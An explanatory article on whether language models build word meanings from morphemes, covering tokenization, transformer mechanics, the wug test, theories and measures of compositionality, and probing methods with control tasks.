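# Whether neural networks learn compositional meaning from the parts of words, and what counts as evidence

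## What are the parts of a word, and how does a language model receive them?

Morphology is the branch of linguistics that studies the internal structure of words. Many words have parts with their own meanings. "Unhappiness" contains "un-", "happy" and "-ness", and an English speaker who had never met the word could still work out that it means the state of not being happy. Readers often need this skill. According to research reviewed in *Morphemes in the wild* (Korochkina, Marelli and Rastle, 2026), most of the unfamiliar words people encounter are new combinations of parts they may already know.

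Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also use words like "unhappiness" correctly, but they may not work out the meaning the way people do. A network trained on a large share of the written web has processed "unhappiness" so many times that it may not need any knowledge of "un-" to use the word. Testing whether networks build meanings from parts therefore requires ruling out memorization and looser kinds of resemblance between words. A further complication, absent from human reading, is that language models often receive text in pieces that don't match the meaningful parts of words.

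### Morphemes

A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning or grammatical function. In "unhappiness", the base, or stem, is "happy". English affixes attach to the stem either in front, as prefixes ("un-"), or behind, as suffixes ("-ness"). The order of attachment matters because the "un-" in this word attaches to adjectives, and "-ness" turns adjectives into nouns. The word is therefore usually analyzed hierarchically, as "unhappy" plus "-ness".

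Affixes can inflect a word or derive a new one. Inflection changes a word's grammatical form. For example, "created" is still the verb "create", in the past tense. Derivation makes a new word, such as the noun "creation", which has its own dictionary entry. A third process, compounding, joins two stems, as in "boyfriend". Inflection is generally the most regular of these, and speakers can't avoid it, since new nouns eventually need plurals. Derivation applies less consistently, and a learner (human or machine) may master the plural long before "-ness".

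### How far the parts predict the whole

Semantic transparency is the degree to which the meanings of a word's parts predict the meaning of the word. Marelli and Baroni, in *Affixation in Semantic Space* (2015), contrast "redo", which means to do again, with "recycle", which has the same prefix but doesn't mean to cycle again. Words with suffixes vary in the same way. A "dealer" is someone who deals, but the meaning of "courteous" is now far from that of "court".

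Most of the interesting words fall between those whose parts clearly explain their meaning and those with no meaningful parts. Korochkina and colleagues compare four words that end in "-er". In "teacher", the suffix clearly marks the person who does the action. Its contribution to "dresser" is less clear. "Grocer" looks like "teacher", but "groc" means nothing in present-day English. "Corner" has no suffix and resembles "corn" only by chance. The same affix can also contribute differently to different words. A typist is someone who types, but a racist is not someone who races. Compounds vary too. A snowman is a man-like figure made of snow, while a mailman is a man who delivers mail. *LADEC*, a database of English compounds, contrasts "blueberry" with "honeymoon", where neither "honey" nor "moon" seems to help explain the meaning.

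Korochkina and colleagues report an earlier analysis of how often spelling misleads in 1,200 books popular with British children and adolescents. An algorithm that used only spelling could clearly identify the affix in only half of the prefixed words and a third of the suffixed ones. It was also likely to find a false affix, such as the "-er" in "corner", in about 5% of words that have no internal parts. Spelling alone therefore gives a learner useful but noisy evidence about a word's parts.

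Researchers can measure transparency by representing each word as a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes which other words occur near it in a large body of text. Words that occur near similar words get vectors that point in similar directions, so the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how related their meanings are. Marelli, Amenta and Crepaldi (2014), in *Semantic transparency in free stems*, used this method to score stems. For each stem, they averaged its cosines with the common words that begin with the same letters, giving frequent words more weight. "Widow" scores higher than "corn" because "widower" and "widowhood" keep the meaning of "widow", while "corner" and "corny" have little to do with corn.

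The wider comparison used 325 stems from older experiments. Stems that those experiments had paired with transparent words averaged 0.72 on this score, while stems paired with opaque words averaged 0.50. People also recognized the stems paired with transparent words faster, in 553 milliseconds compared with 581.

In the older experiments, a word flashes on the screen too briefly for the reader to notice, and the reader then has to recognize a second word. "Farmer" speeds up recognition of "farm", and "courteous" regularly speeds up recognition of "court", though researchers dispute how the two effects compare in size. Readers thus seem to split off anything that looks like a suffix, even when the split gives the wrong meaning. Finding the parts of a word is therefore separate from building its meaning from them, and evidence for the first is not yet evidence for the second.

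### Tokens

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers, not as letters or morphemes. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into pieces called tokens, which come from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that list.

The most widely used way to draw up the list of word pieces is byte-pair encoding, a compression algorithm from 1994 that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted to words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. Translation networks of the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not handle any others. This was a serious handicap in German, which writes compounds such as "sewage water treatment plant" as single words. The three researchers examined 100 rare items from their German data and counted 56 compounds, 21 names and five words with a transparent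 affix, like the German for "sweetish". A network with access to the pieces might translate many of these one piece at a time.

The procedure merges symbols based on how often they occur together, not on what they mean. It starts from single characters, with a special mark at the end of each word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols in the training text, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this until it reaches the number of merges the designer chose.

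In the paper's toy example, a text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. The pairs "e"+"s", "s"+"t" and "t"+end-mark each occur nine times, more than any other, so the first three merges produce "est" with its end-mark, which happens to be a real English suffix. The next two produce "low", a real stem. After ten merges, however, "newest" has been merged into one symbol, so its suffix is no longer a separate symbol. "Widest" has become "wi", "d", "est", and "lower" has become "low", "e", "r". The stem "low" now has two symbols, one for the complete word with its end-mark and one for the beginning of a longer word. Most current tokenizers mark the start of a word instead, so "happy" after a space and "happy" inside "unhappy" are different entries with different numbers.

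Frequency and morphology overlap, then, because common suffixes are common strings. They overlap unreliably. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, give an example where the tokenizer for Llama 2, a language model from Meta, cuts "directing" into "direct" and "ing", just as a linguist would. Their example for the opposite case is "unhappiness", which may arrive as "un", "h", "appiness". Here the prefix survives by luck, and the cut runs straight through the stem. Very frequent words usually arrive whole, so that "cat" and "cats" can be two unrelated numbers. (How much the choice of tokenizer affects a model's skill with words is an experimental question of its own.)

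Word pieces helped the translation networks somewhat, by letting them translate some words part by part. On rare German words, the best byte-pair system of Sennrich and colleagues scored 41.8 on a scale that combines precision and recall, against 36.8 for a network that looked up unknown words in a dictionary. On words absent from the training data, the dictionary system did better, 36.8 to 33.6. This may be partly because many unknown words are names, which a system can simply copy.

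### "Unhappiness" inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that passes a sequence of vectors, one for each token, through a stack of layers. The smallest version of Llama 2 has 32 layers.

The model first looks up an embedding, a vector of several thousand numbers, for each of the three tokens "un", "h" and "appiness". The values in these vectors start out random, and training adjusts them. The model receives each token only as an ID number, which doesn't encode its spelling. The embeddings of "appiness" and "happy" therefore start out unrelated despite their overlapping spellings, and any later relation between them comes from training.

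Every layer then has two stages. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. For each position the layer multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. A common gloss is that the query describes the information that would be useful at this position, the key describes what a position has to offer, and the value is the content on offer. The layer compares the query at position i with the key at position j by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products (the dot product), and turns the results into shares:

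weight from i to j = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) ÷ the sum of exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d) over all available positions m

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the numbers in a manageable range. The weights from any one position add up to 1. Suppose the weights from "appiness" are 0.5 on "un", 0.3 on "h" and 0.2 on itself (these figures are invented and leave out the rest of the sentence). Attention multiplies each piece's value vector by its weight, adds the results together, multiplies the sum by another matrix, and adds the output to the vector already at "appiness". A layer does this in many attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights.

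In models that generate text, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The vector at "un" in "unhappiness" therefore can't draw on the rest of the word. All the pieces are available only at the last token, "appiness". Some other transformers, such as Google's BERT, are trained to fill in blanks and attend in both directions, so any piece of a word can draw on any other.

The second stage is the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron. It takes the vector at each position separately, multiplies it by a large matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number, multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length, and adds the result to the original vector. The MLP can respond to a particular combination of features by adding something new, which is why many researchers regard MLPs as a place where models store knowledge. Kaplan and colleagues find signs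 that the two stages together reassemble a split word at its last token.

The hidden state is the vector at a given position after a given layer. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at "appiness" into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training slightly adjusts all the matrices and embeddings to raise the probability of the token that did come next, and repeats this for trillions of tokens.

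This objective does not refer to morphemes. A network can learn that "un-" negates if that helps it predict text. It can just as well memorize each of the thousands of words that begin with "un-" separately, since billions of parameters leave plenty of room for them.

### Storing, combining and comparing

*What Language Disorders Reveal About the Mechanisms of Morphological Processing* describes a similar long debate about people, over whether readers take "boyish" apart to reach its meaning or access it as one unit. Other theories, surveyed by Marelli and Baroni, do without stored morphemes. In these theories, "read" and "reader" seem connected because they overlap in form and meaning, and nobody has to build "reader" from "read". This leaves three ways a language model could come to treat a complex word correctly.

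A language model could store the whole word. Its performance would then depend on how often the word occurred in training. Opaque words would be no harder than transparent ones of the same frequency, because "recycle" is as easy to memorize as "redo". For a new word, the model could use only the surrounding sentence.

A language model could combine the parts of a word. It could then understand any transparent word whose parts it knew, even if the word had never occurred in training. It could also partly understand a word with an invented stem. For example, it could work out that an "unflimmable" thing is one that nobody can flim, without knowing what "flim" means. Its characteristic error would be to take opaque words literally, such as reading "recycle" as "cycle again". To avoid this, the model must store such words as exceptions and have some way for the stored meaning to override the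 combined one.

Or it could use analogy, comparing the word with others in memory and extending what holds for them. For familiar words, analogy gives much the same answers as storage. For new words, its success should depend on how closely they resemble stored ones. A new word that closely resembles many stored words is treated as they are, while one that resembles none gets a poor guess. Combination by a general rule predicts no such dependence, since a rule that adds "-s" applies regardless of how the noun sounds, except in the choice of "s", "z" or "ez".

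The three can coexist. Marelli and Baroni pair a combining procedure with a whole-word route, and it would be odd if a large network did only one thing. But all three predict correct behaviour on a word like "unhappiness", which is both common and transparent, so a model's fluent use of such words is very weak evidence for any of them. Opaque words and words that the learner cannot have met provide better evidence.

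### The wug test

The classic way to get words that a learner can't have memorized is to invent them. The psycholinguist Jean Berko reasoned in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) that a child who says "witches" may simply have memorized the word, but a child who has just heard of a "gutch" and calls two of them "gutches" must know something more general.

Berko drew 27 picture cards. The best-known card shows a bird-like creature, which the experimenter calls a wug, and then two of them, and the child has to complete the sentence "There are two ...". Other cards asked for past tenses (a man who knows how to "rick", and did so yesterday), possessives, comparatives and a few derived words, such as a name for a man whose job is to "zib". The children were preschoolers aged four to five and first graders aged five and a half to seven. Twelve college graduates also took the test,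 and Berko used their answers as the standard for correctness.

For the invented word "wug", 76% of the preschoolers and 97% of the first graders gave the correct plural, "wugs". Berko also included some real words, which make the study a useful model for later tests. For example, the real word "glass" and the invented word "tass" need the same plural ending, an extra syllable.

| Item | Preschoolers correct | First graders correct |
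|---|---|---|
| wugs (invented) | 76% | 97% |
| glasses (real) | 75% | 99% |
| tasses (invented) | 28% | 39% |
| gutches (invented) | 28% | 38% |
| melted (real) | 72% | 74% |
| motted (invented) | 32% | 33% |

Berko's first graders knew only part of the rule for English plurals. They could add the plain "z" ending to new nouns, but most could not apply the longer ending to a new noun to form "tasses", even though they could say "glasses". Most also failed to produce "gutches", the example Berko uses to explain the method. Testing only "glasses" would have hidden this gap between knowing a familiar word and having a working rule. The same gap appears in the past tense, between "melted" and "motted".

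Berko also asked the children why a blackboard is called a blackboard. The experimenters had to be ready to prompt them, because a child might answer "Because it's a blackboard." Berko points out that a person can use a compound correctly for years without noticing that it has two meaningful parts.

Berko's wug test can distinguish generalization from memory of the particular word, but it is much worse at distinguishing a rule from analogy. A child could form "wugs" by analogy with "bugs", "rugs" or "mugs". The adults' answers hint that resemblance plays some part. Many gave "heaves" as the plural of "heaf", presumably by analogy with "leaves", while others said "heafs". Berko accepted both. The test also mainly requires children to go from meaning to form. They see a picture of two creatures and supply the ending, which leaves open whether they could infer the meaning of an unfamiliar derived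 word.

Testing language models with invented words raises two more difficulties. The words must be absent from the training text, which now rules out "wug" because textbooks and web pages have printed its plural for decades. Also, a model receives even a new word as a sequence of familiar tokens, each carrying what the model has learned from the many other words that contain it.

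## What does it mean to say that a network composes meanings?

Suppose a language model explains "unflimmable" correctly. Saying that it composed the meaning is a claim about how it arrived at the explanation, and philosophers have argued for over a century about what such a claim means.

According to the principle of compositionality, the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and on how they combine. How they combine matters because "houseboat" and "boathouse" have the same parts but different meanings. Many philosophers call this Frege's principle, after the logician Gottlob Frege. Frege never explicitly formulated it, as Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, but his former student Rudolf Carnap did.

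Russin and colleagues distinguish two readings of the principle of compositionality, as a claim about a language and as a claim about what goes on in the heads of people who use it. One can be true without the other. English could be perfectly compositional even if a particular model had memorized it word by word.

The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a toy language of ten names and ten predicates, which together make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the twenty meanings and a rule for joining them, while another might know 100 separate facts, one per sentence. Both understand every sentence, so no test on those 100 sentences can distinguish the two speakers. Evans proposed introducing a new name in a single sentence and seeing whether the speaker also understands it with the other predicates. Berko's wug test applies the same idea to words.

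### Why the bare principle is too weak

If the whole "depends only on" the parts, it is a function of them, and any table that pairs each input with one output is a function. Strohmaier's blog post *Compositionality and Transformers* gives an extreme case, a function that returns "True" whatever the parts are. Any network could learn this function, but nobody would call a network compositional for learning it.

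Zadrozny (1994), in *From compositional to systematic semantics*, proved something much more general. Take any set of expressions and any assignment m of meanings to them, however irregular. There is always a second assignment, μ, with two properties:

μ(s·t) = μ(s)(μ(t))  and  μ(s)(s) = m(s)

The first equation makes μ compositional because applying the new meaning of s to the new meaning of t gives the new meaning of s and t joined together. The second lets us recover the original meaning of s from its new meaning.

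The new meaning of a part can be a table that lists what the part means in each combination. Zadrozny's example is "high", which means one thing in "high wall" and another in "high seas". The same approach works for the prefix "re-".

| Input to the new meaning of "re-" | Output | Original meaning read off the output |
|---|---|---|
| new meaning of "do" | new meaning of "redo" | do again |
| new meaning of "heat" | new meaning of "reheat" | heat again |
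| new meaning of "cycle" | new meaning of "recycle" | process for reuse |

"Recycle" now obeys the principle as well as "redo" does. But someone had to write in each row separately, so the table only stores the meanings of whole words. Requiring the function to be computable doesn't rule out the table, since Zadrozny shows that the table is computable whenever the original meanings are. The parts needn't be sensible either. Zadrozny remarks that the construction could start from the meanings of single letters, and it could also start from a token like "appiness".

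A large neural network can store such a table, so we learn almost nothing from knowing only that its vector for a word is a function of its vectors for the word's parts.

### Restricting the meanings or the function

Several philosophers and linguists objected that Zadrozny had replaced the real meanings with something else. In particular, two synonyms could end up with different tables. Lappin and Zadrozny answer in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* that this happens only when compositionality requires it. "Bike" and "cycle" are close to synonyms as verbs, but "recycle" does not mean "bike again", so no compositional assignment can give the two stems the same meaning and still get "recycle" right.

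The exchange does suggest a way to make the principle testable. If researchers fix the meanings of the parts beforehand, and synonyms must share a meaning, then a pair like "bike" and "cycle" can refute it. But this restriction rules out little for language models, because two stems almost never have exactly the same embedding, so a table can almost always have a separate entry for each.

The other remedy is to restrict the function, which Zadrozny illustrates with numerals. If we cut "472" into "47" and "2", its value is 10 × 47 + 2, and the same formula works for every numeral cut before its last digit. If we cut it after the first digit, into "4" and "72", its value is 100 × 4 + 72, but for "4" and "725" the multiplier has to be 1,000. Zadrozny proves that no polynomial in the values of the two parts gives the right answer for all numerals cut this way. So whether a simple rule exists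 can depend on where we cut the strings, even when the strings and their meanings stay the same. By the same reasoning, a model might have a simple rule for "happi" plus "ness" and none for "h" plus "appiness".

Even polynomials are too broad a class if they can be arbitrarily complicated, because there is always a polynomial that reproduces a given finite list of values. The restriction has to be tight relative to the amount of data.

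### Systematicity and the challenge to neural networks

The most influential demand for something stronger came from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They started from two facts about people. Our ability to understand sentences is productive, meaning that finite knowledge lets us understand an unlimited number of them. It is also systematic, in that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorized a huge phrase book could easily understand one of these sentences but not the other, since one can learn any page without the others.

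Systematicity in turn requires each word to contribute roughly the same meaning to every expression it occurs in. "Kick" and "bucket" don't contribute their usual meanings to "kick the bucket", so knowing the two words is little help in understanding the idiom.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about sentences. They thought vocabulary was like a phrase book, learned one item at a time, because knowing "cat" tells you nothing about "deciduous conifer". Words with affixes fall somewhere between sentences and vocabulary in this respect. "Sadness" is a vocabulary item, but anyone who knows "sad" and "kindness" should be able to work out what it means. Baroni (2019), in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks*, notes that someone who knows that "super-" attaches to adjectives to form adjectives can in principle understand "super-good", "super-super-good"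 and so on without end.

For Baroni, a rule is systematic if it applies in the same way to everything of the right type. He adds that a system can be productive without such a rule, for instance by handling new cases according to their similarity to old ones. English itself would fail a strict test of systematicity, because "-ist" refers to someone who does an activity in "typist" but someone who holds a belief in "racist". For words, it makes more sense to ask how consistent an affix's contribution is.

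The 1988 paper criticised connectionism, the research programme that modelled the mind with neural networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the representations in these networks had no real parts. Suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by switching on the features John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object. Adding "and Bill hates Sally" switches on three more. The same six features would be on for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". Finer features, such as John-as-lover-of-Mary, would distinguish the two sentences, but the network would need roughly one feature for every possible sentence. Words raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A list of the parts "un-", "lock" and "-able" doesn't settle whether an "unlockable" door is one that nobody can lock or one that somebody can unlock.

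They conceded that a network could be wired up to run a system of symbols with proper parts, but in their view the symbols would then explain the systematicity and the network would only be the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma in which connectionism either fails to explain systematic thought or fails to be an alternative to the symbolic theory. The second possibility was a serious problem for theorists of the mind, but it matters much less here because a network that implements a symbol system does compose meanings.

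### Tensor products

The obvious ways of combining vectors, such as addition, lose structure. The vectors for "house" and "boat" have the same sum in either order, so "houseboat" and "boathouse" would have identical vectors. *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (Smolensky, 1988) describes a method that gives them different vectors. This method became one of the main replies to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

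Each part gets two vectors. The filler vector encodes which part it is, and the role vector encodes its place in the structure. Multiplying every number in the filler by every number in the role gives a grid called the tensor product, written filler ⊗ role. The representation of the whole word is the sum of the grids:

kindness = (kind ⊗ stem role) + (-ness ⊗ affix role)

This example calculation uses small invented vectors: kind = (3, 1), -ness = (1, 2), stem role = (1, 1) and affix role = (1, −1).

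| | Top row of grid | Bottom row of grid |
|---|---|---|
| kind ⊗ stem role | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| -ness ⊗ affix role | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| Sum ("kindness") | 4, 2 | 3, −1 |

To find the word's stem, we take the dot product of each row of the sum with the stem role. This gives 4 + 2 = 6 and 3 − 1 = 2. Dividing by 2, the dot product of the stem role with itself, gives (3, 1), which is "kind". The dot products with the affix role are 4 − 2 = 2 and 3 + 1 = 4, and dividing these by 2 gives (1, 2), which is "-ness".

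The recovery is this simple because the two role vectors are at right angles. Smolensky shows that recovery is still exact, with a slightly different read-out vector, as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If a structure has too many roles for that, each recovered part includes some of the others, and this error grows gradually. A role can also be a tensor product itself. In Smolensky's example, the vowel in "week" fills the role "between w and k", which is built from the vectors for the two consonants.

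None of the four numbers in the sum belongs to "kind" alone, but replacing "kind" with "sad" changes one term and leaves the other unchanged. In that sense, a vector can have parts. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's work among several models that people had offered as answers to the challenge, and says it was generally unclear whether they succeeded. One reason for doubt is that Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted an architecture that guarantees systematicity. A network that can hold tensor products doesn't guarantee it, because the same network can also store the meaning of each phrase separately, as a phrase book does.

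There are two further gaps for language models. First, Smolensky notes that the construction is a mathematical description, which a network need not carry out. Second, the grid for "recycle" is just as orderly as the grid for "redo". Each grid records only which parts the word has and where, so the word's meaning still has to be worked out.

### Measuring how compositional a set of vectors is

Real vectors will rarely fit any rule exactly, so several researchers have proposed measures of degree. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, introduced tree reconstruction error, or TRE. The researcher first decides how each item divides into parts, and chooses a distance δ and a composition function, written *. An optimizer then searches for the part vectors η that best reproduce the model's own vectors f(x). For words x with two parts, a and b:

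η̂ = the η that minimizes the sum, over all words x, of δ(f(x), ηₐ * η_b)

TRE(x) = δ(f(x), η̂ₐ * η̂_b)

The average over all words is the score for the whole set, and zero means a perfect fit.

Suppose the function is addition and the words are "kindness", "kindly", "hardness" and "hardly". A perfect fit requires "kindly" minus "kindness" to equal "hardly" minus "hardness", because both differences must be "-ly" minus "-ness". "Hardly" no longer means "in a hard way", so the equation will probably fail, leaving an error above zero. But if the data contain only "kindness" and "hardly", which share no parts, the search can always reach zero error. The measure is therefore informative only when the same parts recur in many words.

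Zadrozny's problem also arises here, because Andreas proves that if no two items have the same division into parts, some composition function always brings the error to zero. The evaluator therefore has to choose a restricted function in advance. *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) removes another degree of freedom by taking the vectors of the parts from the language model instead of searching for the ones that fit best.

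Andreas tested the measure on English two-word compounds that people had rated for compositionality, using addition to combine the words' representations. "Application form" and "polo shirt" had some of the lowest errors, and "lip service" and "nest egg" had some of the highest. Compounds rated as more compositional tended to have lower errors, but the correlation was modest (−0.34).

A second experiment shows that a low error does not guarantee good communication. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks to communicate about objects in codes they invented. Pairs with more compositional codes lost less performance on unfamiliar objects, but they also tended to communicate worse overall. Many used trivial codes, such as sending the same message every time, which is very easy to reconstruct from parts. Good generalization also did not require a low error. Two codes with errors of 4.30 and 2.96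 scored almost the same on new objects, 0.61 and 0.59.

Measures based on description length address lookup tables more directly, by measuring their length. In *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny considers 1,000 combinations of ten verbs and 100 nouns, all regular except "kick bucket". Listing every combination with its meaning takes 18,000 symbols, while a grammar with a general rule and a few special ones takes fewer than 300. Zadrozny's revised definition counts a semantics as compositional only if it is the shortest encoding that obeys the principle of compositionality, and covers as many expressions as possible. This excludes the lookup table because, although it obeys the principle, the grammar is shorter.

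Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, express a similar idea as a ratio:

C(Z) = K(Z) ÷ K(Z | W)

Z is the set of vectors, and W describes each of them as a sequence of discrete parts. K(Z) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the vectors. K(Z | W) is the length of the shortest program that outputs them given the parts, including any code or data needed to correct errors. With 100 stems and ten affixes, a lookup table has to hold 1,000 word vectors, while addition needs only 110 part vectors. The table therefore scores low because it makes the denominator, K(Z | W), large. Giving every word the same vector also scores low, because it makes the numerator, K(Z), tiny.

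In the general definition, W is whatever set of symbols compresses the vectors best. A researcher can also fix W in advance, for example as morphemes or tokens. Elmoznino and colleagues suggest scoring tokenizers this way but leave it to future work. The main drawback is that no procedure can compute K exactly, so researchers have to estimate it, and the result can depend on the compression method they choose.

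*Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer definition, which addresses where compositional structure arises. It compares the best compressed model of a whole with the best models of its pieces, and measures the information in the model of the whole that the models of the pieces don't supply. If a text contains "kindness" only once, for example, storing "-ness" as a separate unit saves no space, but it may save space once that text is joined to another containing "sadness" and "illness". An advantage of this definition is that nobody has to specify the parts or the rule beforehand. However, it describes structure in data and doesn't establish that a model trained on the data uses that structure.

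### What a word-level claim has to specify

Consider the claim that a language model composes the meanings of nouns in "-ness". As it stands, hardly any result could refute it.

Anyone who claims that a network composes a word's meaning from its parts needs to identify the parts and their vectors, which is a problem if "kindness" is a single token. They also need to specify what the composition produces, such as the hidden state at the end of the word after a particular layer, or the model's answer to a question about what the word means.

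Suppose the proposed function is a matrix that turns a stem's vector into the noun's, and each vector has 4,096 numbers. The matrix then has almost 17 million adjustable entries. It can fit any outputs for up to 4,096 stems, provided their vectors are linearly independent, so a perfect fit to a few hundred nouns is not evidence of composition. The test needs nouns that were not used to fit the matrix, but whose stems and affixes the model has learned from other words.

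A rule's success on those nouns should be compared with the result of using the stem's vector alone. "Kindness" is related to "kind", so the vector for "kind" may already be a good guess, and a rule that does no better has learned nothing about "-ness". To test whether the rule does better than analogy, it can be compared with copying the pattern of the most similar known noun. The rule should also do worse on opaque words, whose meanings don't follow from their parts. If it doesn't, it is probably drawing on stored whole words.

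All of this concerns whether the model's vectors fit a rule. A stronger claim is that the model uses the parts to work out the meaning. If it does, replacing the vector for one part while the model is running should change its answer in the way the rule implies.

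## What can probes and interventions show about a network's insides?

Researchers can try to read a property off a model's vectors, usually with a probe, or they can change the vectors while the model runs and see what happens to the output. Reading is easier but supports weaker claims, and with words the results are especially easy to misinterpret.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's vectors, leaving the model itself unchanged. Suppose we want to know whether hidden states distinguish nouns that name a quality, such as "kindness" and "warmth", from other words. We run the model on a few thousand sentences, save the hidden state h at the last token of each word after some layer, and label each one as a quality noun or not. The simplest probe has a weight vector w and a constant b:

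P(quality noun) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. We then test the probe on examples it did not train on and repeat the procedure for the other layers.

If the probe gets 95% right where guessing would get 50%, the hidden states contain something that separates the two groups. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of current methods, stresses that this shows very little about how the model works. Later layers may never use the information, which could be left over from an earlier step. The probe may also rely on something that merely correlates with the property. A low score is also inconclusive, because the model may encode the property in a form too complicated for a simple probe to detect.

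A model that had stored "kindness" as a unit would presumably still represent it as a noun for a quality. Even a perfect probe for that information therefore can't show whether the model built it from "kind" and "-ness" or retrieved it whole.

### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe can learn almost any labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success might come from its own ability to memorize. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word occurred. If "dog" draws label 17, every "dog" in the text is a 17. Since the labels have nothing to do with language, a probe can learn them only by recognizing individual words and memorizing what goes with each. The measure is a subtraction:

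selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tried this on part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, using vectors from ELMo, a language model that predates the dominance of transformers.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

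The large probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helps it memorize. Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones, can also change how layers compare. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

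*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best possible strategy is to memorize each word's label. This is a good reason not to treat selectivity as a precise measurement, though low selectivity is still a warning that the probe may be memorizing.

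Giving each whole word a random label measures how easily a probe could memorize "kindness", but not how easily it could recognize "-ness". For word parts, it makes more sense to assign the random labels to the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for a probe that might be reading a step's position in a chain of reasoning, by giving all the hidden states at one position the same random label. The equivalent for morphology would be one random label per affix, or one per stem.

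### Measuring the effort

Accuracy also ignores how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore score a probe by the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels. Imagine two people who both have the hidden states, while only one has the labels. The sender transmits a first batch of labels without any help. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use it to compress the next batch, and so on. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 but only about 0.014 bits at p = 0.99. With K possible labels and t₁ examples in the first batch, the total is:

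L = t₁ log₂ K − the sum, over all later examples, of log₂ p(correct label)

If the vectors have a clear structure, the probe learns it from a few examples and can then predict the remaining labels easily. Random labels stay hard to predict, because learning the label for "dog" doesn't help the probe predict the label for "cat".

On ELMo's embeddings, the standard probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on parts of speech (93.7%). Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo encodes random labels better than parts of speech. Description length, where lower is better, gives the sensible order, with 173 kilobits for parts of speech and 302 for the random labels. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of them, while description length gave the right order in all ten.

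They also replaced every layer above ELMo's embeddings with random numbers. On another part-of-speech dataset, a probe on the first random layer still scored 95.7%, with a description length of 294 kilobits, compared with 97.8% and 192 kilobits for the trained layer. A probing result is therefore hard to interpret unless it is compared with one from an untrained network. The best comparison may be a network with different training. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses description-length probes to compare the sound features encoded by a network that inflects words with those encoded by a network that only copies words.

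### Shortcuts that are special to words

Suppose the tokenizer splits "kindness" into "kind" and "ness", and splits "sadness" and "boldness" the same way. A probe for nouns that name qualities can then score very well by detecting the token "ness". That token was already in the input, so a high score doesn't show that the model has done anything with it.

*Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (Antall and Saha, 2026) studies Tagalog, which inserts some affixes inside the stem, so "sulat" (write) becomes "sumulat" (wrote). Antall and Saha built a tokenizer that puts the stem back together and gives the affix its own token. They then probed for voice, the grammatical category that these affixes mark. A baseline that only checked which affix token was present scored 100%, so they concluded that the probe had no value as evidence and did not count it.

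Shared spelling can help a probe even when words share no token, because models learn something about spelling during training even though they never receive the letters. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) trained a model on words cut into three-letter pieces and probed it for information about characters. Accuracy was at chance (50.1%) for pieces at the start of a word, but 80.3% for pieces inside a word, where the preceding letters limit what can follow. Vectors for "kindness" and "harness" might therefore have something in common just because both words end in the same letters.

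A probe for "has a suffix" could also succeed fairly well by detecting long, rare words. Words with affixes tend to be longer and have more tokens than words without them, and they tend to be rarer than their stems. Researchers usually address this by matching the two groups on length, number of tokens and frequency.

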